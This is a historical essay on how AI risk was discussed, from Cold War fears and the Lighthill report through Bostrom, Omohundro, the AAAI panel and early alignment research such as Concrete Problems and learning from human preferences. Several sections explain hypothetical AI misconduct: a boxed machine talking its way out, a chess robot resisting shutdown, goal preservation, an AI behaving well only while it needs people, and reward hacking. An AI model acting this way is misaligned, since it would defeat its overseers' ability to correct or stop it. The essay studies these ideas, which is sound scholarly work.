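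The fear of uncontrollable machines that reached a mass audience in the 1960s was about nuclear missiles. A president would have two or three hours to recall bombers, but only minutes to decide whether to fire missiles, which could not be recalled. In the novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), one burnt-out component leads to the bombing of Moscow. Residents of Pomona, California, whose automatic garage doors had opened during a nearby missile test, wondered whether opening the doors might launch a missile. Governments already had ways to act on fears about nuclear weapons without forming an opinion about AI, and in 1963 they agreed to a treaty limiting nuclear tests.

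A writer named Cade came close to joining the two subjects in 1966. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he argued that rival nations would feel forced to hand their major decisions to superhuman machines, because a nation that did so would come to dominate the others. Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, which later became a film, told much the same story that year.

### The Lighthill report

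AI policy changed sharply once in this period, in Britain, because of the field's poor performance. *A brief history of AI* (2021) calls the 1960s the field's first summer and lists the chatbot ELIZA and the mobile robot Shakey among the decade's impressive demonstrations. The Science Research Council, which funded research at British universities, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field.

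Lighthill's report, published in 1973, concluded that AI had fallen far short of its researchers' promises. He put much of the blame on the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program has to search grows so fast that methods that work on small problems fail on realistic ones. Samuel had met the same difficulty in checkers, where Burck put the number of possible choices in a game at 10<sup>40</sup>. Lighthill thought industrial automation and computer models of the brain were each worth pursuing, but he saw little value in the general-purpose robotics meant to connect them. The council cut its support, and British AI research shrank to a few universities.

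This counts as a small punctuation, since the field lost most of its support after an outsider described it in a new and unfavourable way. The venue stayed the same, because the council that had funded the research also commissioned the report and acted on it. The episode also shows that a funder could stop AI research when it had a reason it recognised. Lighthill's reason, that AI did not work, probably made AI risk harder to take seriously, because people who accepted it had little cause to fear an AI takeover.

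### The futurists

By the late 1980s, the people developing the idea that intelligent machines might destroy humanity were mostly futurists, and many of them looked forward to the technology. The roboticist Hans Moravec acknowledged in 1988 that such machines "threaten our existence". He still wanted to build them and saw no reason to call for restrictions, because he thought that a culture without them would sooner or later succumb to a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster.

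In 1993, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented a paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium on the "singularity", the point at which machines more intelligent than people make the future unpredictable. He drew heavily on Good and considered human extinction a possible result. He also argued that locking such a machine up would not work. He compared the machine to a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would lead to escape. Wiener had worried that people would be too slow to correct a machine, and Vinge added that a machine could exploit their slowness. But NASA did not regulate AI, and the symposium's participants had no decision to make about it.

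Much of the discussion took place among the Extropians, a group of technological optimists who hoped to overcome ageing and the limits of human intelligence. Their mailing list, launched in 1991, hosted hundreds of discussions, some of which contained early versions of ideas that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky later published. By Muehlhauser's account, subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. The Extropians therefore developed the idea among people who already found it interesting, whereas Wiener had sought as much publicity as possible. The list kept people discussing the subject and brought together some of the people who later worked on it, but it had no authority to make decisions.

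The futurists' enthusiasm also affected the image of AI risk, because anyone who heard about the danger from them was likely to hear about the end of ageing too, and could dismiss both together. Burden et al. report that the astronomer Martin Rees, who took other threats to humanity very seriously, placed Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". He compared belief in the singularity to the Christian belief in the Rapture. Rees had no AI business to protect, so his scepticism is hard to explain as an insider defending his own interests.

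### Bill Joy's article in *Wired*

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the futurists' ideas to a much larger audience in April 2000 with an article in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". The article grew partly out of a conversation with Kurzweil and drew on Moravec's work. Joy warned that the products of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might be able to copy themselves, and that small groups could misuse them without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons require. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research that was too dangerous, which was a narrower proposal than Butler's wish to give up machines altogether.

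The article drew wide attention, partly because the warning came from someone who had helped build the computer industry. It led to no lasting institution for AI risk. The Singularity Institute was founded the same year, but set out to build advanced AI safely rather than give it up.

Baumgartner and Jones's theory offers a plausible explanation. Public alarm has to produce an institution before it fades, and Joy's remedy made that difficult. Relinquishment would have required governments and companies around the world to abandon parts of three fields, and no institution had authority over all of them. AI had no equivalent of the reactor licensing hearings, so readers Joy had convinced had no obvious place to object.

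But officials might have ignored even a modest and well-aimed proposal in 2000, because AI could do little then that looked dangerous. The response to Joy's article doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because the technology was weak and the remedy was also impractical. It does show that a frightening image, a respected messenger and heavy press coverage were not enough to produce a binding decision.

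## Philosophers and research institutes, 2000–2014

When Bill Joy's article appeared in 2000, the most familiar picture of dangerous AI was still a robot that rebels. By 2014, people who worked on AI risk usually pictured a machine that pursues the goal its designers gave it very competently and destroys humanity in the process. Wiener's bottle factory was an early version of this idea. Later writers added the argument that almost any goal could lead a capable enough machine to resist its operators, and they found universities willing to employ people to work on it.

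### A machine with the wrong goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, expected the first AI that could rewrite itself to become far more intelligent than people very quickly. In a passage that Burden et al. quote, he wrote that it would, at least potentially, have "nearly absolute physical power over our world". If so, guards and off switches would be useless, and the outcome would depend entirely on what the AI was trying to do. He used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI that is generally benevolent and whose actions benefit humanity on the whole. In his early design, the AI's main goal was to become friendlier, and it would refine its idea of friendliness as it gained experience.

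This left open who decides what benefits humanity. Yudkowsky's answer was "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, then act on the wishes they would have in common. Burden et al. point out that he did not settle how much agreement this requires. He meant it as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint, and he has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. But his approach turned AI risk into a problem for mathematicians and philosophers. On his view, a machine had to have the right goal before anyone switched it on, so they could start work long before anyone knew how to build it.

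In *Existential Risks*, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) placed the danger from AI in the wider category of existential risk. He sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. He classed a stolen car as a personal risk that its owner can endure, and genocide as a local risk that its victims cannot. An existential risk threatens all of humanity, with an outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

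Bostrom then listed ways in which humanity might suddenly die out, roughly in order of probability. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

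This classification put AI next to nuclear war and asteroid strikes, which scientists already took seriously. It also made the risk harder to dismiss, because Bostrom counted a danger as a risk if people could not rule it out on the evidence they had, even if it later turned out to be impossible. He cited the worry, before the first atomic test, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. By this standard, a sceptic has to do more than point out that nobody has shown that an AI catastrophe can happen.

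The futurists' influence was still visible. Bostrom says in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* that the work grew out of a talk at a gathering of Foresight, a nanotechnology group. His definition of existential risk includes a future in which people survive but never develop into "posthumanity", an outcome that only someone who wants humanity to develop that way would call a catastrophe. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the futurist think tank IEET, notes that writers more often use the term to mean human extinction.

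Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gave the best-known example of the new image. In it, a well-meaning team mistakenly builds a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, and it converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Asking for only a million paperclips may not help because, as Burden et al. explain, the machine could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it might turn the planet into equipment for checking. But Bostrom later acknowledged that the endless checking depends on the machine having no better use for its resources, so a designer might prevent it by making the machine take into account the resources that checking uses.

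### Why almost any goal might be dangerous

Samuel's question from 1960 still needed an answer. A machine that makes too many paperclips is only a nuisance if someone can unplug it, and a machine without a will of its own seems to have no reason to resist. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that the machine's goal would give it a reason. He presented the argument in a ten-minute talk at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, using the example of a chess-playing robot. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicts that unless the robot's designers are very careful, it will behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

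He began with a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, regardless of how it works inside. Such a system loses by having inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. A standard theorem in economics shows that an agent that avoids such losses acts as if it gives every outcome a score, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

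expected utility of an action = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

Suppose the chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins, and it expects to win 100 more if it stays on and none if its operator switches it off. A plan to stop the operator that has only a one in ten chance of working is worth ten games on average, so the robot tries it, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike the operator.

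Omohundro derived several other "drives" in the same way, and defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. A system that can improve its own software will perform better from then on. It will protect its goal from changes, because a future version with a different goal would win fewer games. It will also seek computers, energy and matter, since these help with almost any goal. He thought forbidding self-improvement was hopeless, because an intelligent system would try to get around the ban.

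Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) turned the argument into two theses. One, the orthogonality thesis, holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom used it to answer the hope that a very intelligent machine would be too wise to care about paperclips. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which a machine could have without wisdom or kindness. Even if moral truths exist and understanding them would motivate anyone, a machine could be excellent at planning without ever understanding them.

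The instrumental convergence thesis is a more general version of Omohundro's argument. It is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue several intermediate goals because those goals are useful for a wide range of final goals. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and he pointed out that people fill in tax returns without having a drive to do so. He was also more careful than Omohundro about exceptions.

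| Intermediate goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | Software that can copy itself has less need to protect any one copy |
| Keeping the same final goal | A later version with another goal would not pursue the present one | Others may trust the agent more if it adopts a new goal, such as keeping promises |
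| Greater intelligence | Better decisions make success likelier | The agent may have reliable experts to ask |
| Better technology | The agent can do more with what it has | Developing the technology may cost more than it is worth |
| More resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any purpose | Rivals may already hold everything within reach |

The orthogonality thesis is easier to accept than the convergence thesis, but it establishes less than people sometimes infer, because it concerns which machines are possible, not which ones anybody is likely to build. The convergence thesis concerns behaviour, but it applies most strongly to an agent with long-term goals, a good understanding of the world and no serious rivals. A chess program in 2008 had none of these, since it only searched for moves on a board and had no concept of an operator.

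The argument's relevance to real AI therefore depends on whether powerful systems will pursue goals in the way it assumes. Omohundro thought competition and self-improvement would push almost all of them towards doing so. Burden et al. reply that people are generally intelligent and do not obviously maximise anything. Nobody could settle this by experiment at the time, which is partly why philosophers could do so much of the work and AI researchers could easily ignore it.

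### What the universities gave, and what they took back

The first institution devoted to AI risk, Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, was not part of a university. It later gave up its plan to build a safe superintelligence, turned to the safety problems that advanced AI would pose, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It could pay people to think about AI risk, but it could not offer degrees, established academic posts or affiliation with a famous institution.

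Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2005 and directed it throughout its existence. The institute worked on many subjects besides AI risk, including human enhancement and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. That breadth may have helped, because AI risk appeared as one of several large questions about humanity's future rather than as the cause of a single group.

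Academic publishers also took up the subject. The journal *Minds and Machines* published Bostrom's two theses. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky in a Cambridge handbook, began with the near-term ethics of AI and ended with machines more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky, who had no university education, was now being published in a standard academic reference book.

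In 2010 David Chalmers, a philosopher already famous for his work on consciousness, published a long analysis of the singularity in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He broke Good's argument into three steps: people will eventually build AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and that will lead to AI as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Each step holds only if nothing prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The last step also requires that improvements in intelligence do not run into diminishing returns, an obstacle Chalmers discussed.

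In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), David Chalmers considered confining an AI to a simulated world until people knew it was safe. He concluded that a perfect seal would be pointless, because people could not learn anything from a system they never observed. The Journal of Consciousness Studies, which had published the paper, devoted two issues in 2012 to replies by philosophers, AI researchers and futurists, including Daniel Dennett and Ray Kurzweil. The replies did not produce agreement, but they showed that a philosopher could now discuss the subject in print without belonging to a futurist group.

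The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-developer Jaan Tallinn, and Martin Rees, who had earlier put Vinge and Kurzweil on the visionary fringe. Rees could help found the centre without changing his mind about the singularity, because it studied several threats, grouped under Bostrom's category of existential risk. Tallinn was willing to donate money he had made in technology. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* lists Elon Musk among the Oxford institute's funders.

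None of this gave anyone authority over AI research. The institutes could make a policy image of AI risk respectable, but others would have to act on it.

The Future of Humanity Institute's survival depended on Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. In its closing statement, the institute reported "administrative headwinds" within the faculty, which froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Anders Sandberg, one of its senior researchers, described "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" in his final report, quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*. Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform", according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*.

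The university called the closure a difficult decision and praised the institute's contribution. The LessWrong post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* reproduces part of the university's reply and dismisses it as a "non-statement". Cherwell's headline refers to critics' objections to the institute's ideas, but the university did not publicly give these as its reason. Most of the detailed explanation therefore comes from the institute's side. Sandberg did not blame only the faculty, however, and admitted that the institute had made serious mistakes in communicating with people outside it. He compared it to a fish that "grew too big for its hole".

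A shortage of donors does not seem to have been the main problem, since the faculty had forbidden the institute to raise funds. The institute closed a year after governments took up AI risk, when its subject was more prominent than ever. By then some of its work had moved elsewhere. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* mentions the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had begun in the institute and become independent.

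### AI researchers consider the question, 2008–2009

While philosophers were developing this image, the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), also examined the subject. Its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, told The New York Times in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that the association would sooner or later have to make some sort of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He added that technologists were replacing religion and that their ideas resembled the Rapture, the same comparison Rees had made.

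In 2008 Horvitz commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Its terms of reference, published by AAAI, cite Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity. The panel was to review and respond to concerns that people might lose control of AI, and to consider guidelines for research and policies that might constrain autonomous systems.

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell. The other members were Alan Mackworth, Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Craig Boutilier, David McAllester, David Parkes, David Waltz, Diana Spears, Edwina Rissland, Greg Cooper, Manuela Veloso, Margaret Boden, Michael Wellman, Milind Tambe, Oren Etzioni, Peter Stone, Sarit Kraus, Sebastian Thrun, Sheila McIlraith, Tom Dean, Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell and Toru Ishida. Most were prominent AI researchers. Nobody from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute sat on the panel.

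The panel's members split into three groups and talked by email and phone for several months before meeting at Asilomar, California, on 21 and 22 February 2009. McAllester's group considered the pace of progress and the loss of control, Tambe's nearer-term developments, and Waltz's ethics and law. Horvitz and Selman (2009) published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that August.

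The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". McAllester's group suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists were comfortable, and directing attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on. The panel's members still agreed that more work on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could estimate how likely one was.

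The other two groups had more definite concerns. The second discussed protecting privacy, helping machines explain their reasoning, and passing control smoothly between machines and people. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learned about its victims and acted secretly, though the chairs knew of no such case yet. The third discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system did unexpected damage, machines that advise on medical treatment or select targets for weapons, and machines that seem to care about people but have no feelings.

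Asilomar was a symbolic choice, because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of modifying genetic material. Horvitz and Selman limited the comparison, noting that the biologists had faced rapid developments and had recently halted some of their own experiments, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing. This is the closest the report comes to explaining the panel's scepticism. It contains no estimate of the probability of losing control and no detailed answer to Omohundro's argument, which was already in print.

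The word "overall" also reflected some disagreement among the participants. McAllester, who chaired the group on control, told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that machines would definitely outthink people eventually, and might within a couple of decades. Fortnow reported this in the blog post *The Singularity* (2009) but disagreed, because he believed that people think in ways no computer can. Other participants became more concerned about different problems. Mitchell told the Times that he had gone in thinking Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off, and had come out wanting to speak up about how much personal data companies collect.

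The panel fits Baumgartner and Jones's picture of insiders better than Samuel's reply to Wiener does. Its experts responded to a frightening image by reassuring the public, recommending better education about the benefits of their work and turning to problems they knew how to handle. The panel also shows that AI researchers were aware of AI risk by 2009, since a professional body had considered it and decided it was not urgent.

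Even so, AAAI was not quite defending a monopoly, since it could not license AI research or exclude anyone from it. Its panel also invited further work on safety, and panel members presented their conclusions to other researchers at a public session in Pasadena that July, according to the programme of IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009). The simplest explanation for their scepticism is that they knew from their daily work with AI that it did not work very well.

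Horvitz thought the panel's questions needed more than one meeting, and in 2014 he persuaded Stanford to host a study of AI's effects on society that would report every five years for a century. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) included loss of control among the study's topics and asked what research could make it less likely. He also worried that premature anxiety about it might slow or stop valuable research. The study made loss of control a lasting item on the profession's agenda, but it had no power to make decisions about it.

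### *Superintelligence* and its readers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014, brought together most of the arguments of the previous decade. Its central practical claim was that people must learn to control a superintelligence before they build one, because they may not get a second chance. Good behaviour in tests would not prove much, because an AI whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people while it needs them and stop once it expects to calculate more digits without them.

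Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached far more people than a philosophy journal could. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates praised it too. Both men had money and access to technology executives, which Oxford's philosophy faculty lacked.

Press coverage did not always preserve the more careful image. The New York Times article *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015) described Musk, Gates and Stephen Hawking as alarmed by "self-aware machines out to do harm to the human race". Bostrom's paperclip maker need not be self-aware and does not set out to harm anyone. Some AI researchers found neither version convincing. Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

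Others had begun to change their minds, and Selman gave an insider's account in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a later talk. He recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency in 2009, when the warnings came from outside AI and seemed too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. He also listed faster computers, more data and heavy commercial investment as reasons, but did not list *Superintelligence* or any other philosophical work.

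That is evidence that rising capability was the cause, at least among researchers, although it is one man's summary and people do not always know what changed their minds. Selman's next proposal shows the philosophers' influence. He wanted safeguards that kept AI systems within acceptable limits, which he called "Friendly AI by design", and thought a ban on the underlying technology would be much harder to agree on.

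## Machine-learning conferences and the engineering image, 2015–2022

In 2014, an AI researcher who had read Bostrom and agreed with him had no obvious way to work on the problem. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where reviewers look for a new method, a proof or an experiment, and an argument about superintelligence usually contains none of these. Over the next few years, a small group restated AI risk as engineering faults that researchers could reproduce in existing programs. This brought the subject into the main conferences but left out much of what had worried the philosophers.

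### Puerto Rico, the open letter and the grants

The Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn and others founded in 2014, invited both sides to San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that few AI researchers could have called fringe. It included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI's sceptical panel. At least four other members of that panel attended.

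This time philosophers and futurists took part too. Bostrom spoke alongside Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, and Yudkowsky and Vinge joined the discussion. The organisers kept journalists out and barred participants from sharing each other's statements without permission. Joy had taken the subject directly to a magazine's readers, but researchers at this meeting could discuss it without worrying that the press would illustrate their remarks with a picture of the Terminator.

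Much of the programme concerned jobs and the law. The open letter that circulated at the meeting was just as broad, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) proposed topics for that research, starting with unemployment, driverless cars, weapons and privacy. For computer scientists they listed four: proving that a system meets its specification, making sure the specification is what people want, keeping intruders out, and keeping the ability to correct a running system.

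The example for the second topic is a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container onto the floor and picks up the same dirt again. It has the same flaw as Wiener's bottle factory, in a form that any programmer would recognise as a bug.

They argued for studying more distant dangers by comparing the research to home insurance. People insure a house without thinking a fire is likely, and in the same way a modest research budget is justified if the chance of human-level AI is more than negligible. They thought few researchers could confidently call that chance negligible, and cited Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The comparison supports spending something but gives no way to work out how much, because insurers know roughly how often houses burn down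 and nobody has a similar figure for human-level AI.

By the end of 2015 nearly 7,000 people had signed. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) mentions research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft among them. The signatures are weak evidence that the field had accepted AI risk, since someone could sign out of an interest in privacy or driverless cars, and signing committed nobody to anything. But they did impress Musk, who gave the institute $10 million. Most of the money was for technical research, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015).

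Nearly 300 teams applied for grants. On 1 July 2015 the institute announced that 37 of them would share about $7 million over up to three years. Several projects, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, were to develop ways for AI systems to learn what people want by observing them. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would study how to keep a superintelligence's interests aligned with human values. Other grants funded a joint Oxford and Cambridge policy centre and work on the economy and on human control of weapons. The largest single award was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015).

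Two recipients, Manuela Veloso and Tom Dietterich, had sat on the AAAI panel. Veloso's project was about making AI systems explain their decisions, which the panel had recommended in 2009. Dietterich wanted systems to detect situations their designers had not anticipated. Neither project required a belief that machines might take over, so the two need not have changed their minds since serving on the panel.

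Musk's money covered only $6 million of these grants. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project then run with the charity evaluator GiveWell, added the remaining $1,186,000. Its reasons, given in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), were that good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded and that this was the first grant competition explicitly meant to bring mainstream academics into the field. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that deep learning, then the most successful branch of AI, was under-represented. Reviewers' advice to ask for less than $100,000 may have put off some leading institutions. Open Philanthropy also listed many friendships and former jobs that connected its staff to applicants and to one of the competition's administrators.

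Open Philanthropy also had reservations that drawing attention to the field might provoke "counterproductive regulation", although on balance it expected the grants to make this less likely. At least one major funder was therefore not seeking a government that would act on AI risk. This makes the move towards machine learning look more like a search for researchers than venue shopping.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

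Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher, helped review the grant applications for Open Philanthropy. The following year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out the research agenda that the grants had lacked. The six researchers who wrote it worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico, and one of the institute's grants supported Christiano. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five ways they happen.

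Negative side effects come from goals that leave things out. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but nobody can list everything a robot might damage. A more general remedy is to penalise any change to the surroundings, but this is hard to define. A robot that loses points whenever the room differs from its original state will also try to stop people from changing it. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but a robot carrying something heavy can cause harm by suddenly doing nothing.

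Reward hacking occurs when a system finds an easy way to score well without doing its job. A robot that earns reward when it sees no mess can close its eyes, and one that earns reward for each mess it cleans can make more messes to clean. A designer might notice that clean offices use more bleach and reward the robot for using bleach, but the robot could then pour bleach down the drain. Real systems had already done such things. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer.

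Sometimes designers know what they want but cannot check it often enough. The cleaning robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it can't ask the staff about every object it finds. Amodei and colleagues called this the problem of scalable oversight. They proposed giving programs their true reward in only a small share of training attempts, perhaps a random 10%, so that for the rest the programs would have to find signs of success that are easier to check.

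The remaining two problems, safe exploration and distributional shift, concern learning. A cleaning robot has to experiment to find out what works, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Researchers had already studied safe exploration a good deal, for example by letting programs make their mistakes in a simulator. Distributional shift occurs when a system trained in one setting has to work in another. A robot that learned to clean factories might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the pets there with soap. Speech-recognition programs trained on clear recordings already did badly on noisy ones, and were often just as confident.

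The first two problems still reflect the philosophers' central idea that the danger comes from a badly specified goal. Parts of Omohundro's argument also appear in passing. If a person's approval determines a program's reward, the program has a reason to coerce that person, and a capable enough program might recognize and avoid a trap its designers had set.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sets aside superintelligence and extinction. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents and that doing so could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They called small accidents a very concrete threat and said the risk of larger ones was harder to gauge. They put the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in a section on other communities, under the heading "Futurist Community".

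As a result, a reader could agree with the whole agenda without believing that AI might destroy humanity. That made the agenda much easier for researchers to take up, but it also removed the step on which Bostrom's case depended. After a robot breaks a vase, someone can switch the robot off and fix it. Bostrom was worried about a machine that prevents the repair, or behaves well until repair is impossible. Methods that keep a robot from breaking vases might not work on such a machine, and nobody had one to test them on.

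The agenda's strength was that it led quickly to experiments. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tested for side effects with a small computer game that rewards a program for reaching a goal. A separate score deducts 5 points if the program leaves a box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, where nobody can move it again. Researchers who disagreed about superintelligence could still agree on which program did better.

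### Learning a goal from comparisons

A joint team from OpenAI and DeepMind ran the most influential experiment. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, so someone has to write a formula for the reward. This is easy in a game with a score and very hard for a task like scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead let people teach the program what to aim for by choosing between examples of its behaviour.

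The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The program acts, and the computer records short clips of what it does.
2. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. They can also call it a tie or decline to compare them.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of behaviour people pick. The program then trains to earn as high a score as possible from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

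The reward model gives each moment of a clip a score. If R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are the total scores of clips A and B, the model predicts a person's choice as follows:

probability that the person prefers A = e<sup>R<sub>A</sub></sup> / (e<sup>R<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>R<sub>B</sub></sup>)

If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's total is one point higher, the probability is about 73%, and if it is three points higher, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people have made. Chess ratings similarly turn a record of wins and losses into a number for each player. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make some mistakes even when the answer is obvious.

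The team first tried tasks that already had a reward formula, which they hid from the program and used to measure its success. In eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary training with the real formula. Seven Atari games were harder, and results varied a good deal even with 5,500 comparisons for each. With human feedback, the program never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than with ordinary training because people rewarded it for any progress towards overtaking.

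The team then taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a good formula. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the programs did. For an Atari game, the team estimated that a day's computing cost about $25 and five hours of labelling at the American minimum wage cost about $36.

In some tests, the team replaced the person with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. When that program made all its comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. An agent playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept the same rally going indefinitely. This was an easily visible example of reward hacking. Providing feedback throughout training reduced the problem.

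The paper appeared at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the largest machine-learning conferences. It mentions Bostrom's book once, when it cites recent concerns about misalignment between people's values and the objectives of AI systems. Reviewers could judge the method without taking a view on those concerns. Two years later, the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) presented the method as one of several ways to train programs with human help. AI companies later used human feedback in their products.

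That success provides little evidence about AI risk, however. The method works when people can recognise good behaviour in a clip of a second or two, and it trains a program to do what looks good to them. It does not protect against a machine whose plans people cannot follow, or one that behaves well because it is being watched.

### Entry into the conferences

Papers on badly specified goals first appeared in conference symposiums and workshops, where researchers present early work. *Concrete Problems* cites one paper from a 2014 AAAI symposium and another from a 2015 AAAI workshop. In 2016 the main NIPS proceedings included a paper by Russell and three Berkeley colleagues about a robot that tries to satisfy a person's wishes as part of a cooperative game. The same year AAAI held a workshop on AI, ethics and society, and by 2020 there was a full conference of that name. *Avoiding Side Effects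 By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) cites several earlier papers on side effects alone.

NeurIPS went further in 2020 and required authors to add a statement about the broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. This is the clearest case of a conference acting as a policy venue, because anyone who wanted to publish there had to comply. But the rule covered consequences of every kind, so an author could write about bias or energy use and never mention AI risk. It also did not affect what companies built. The next year NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist.

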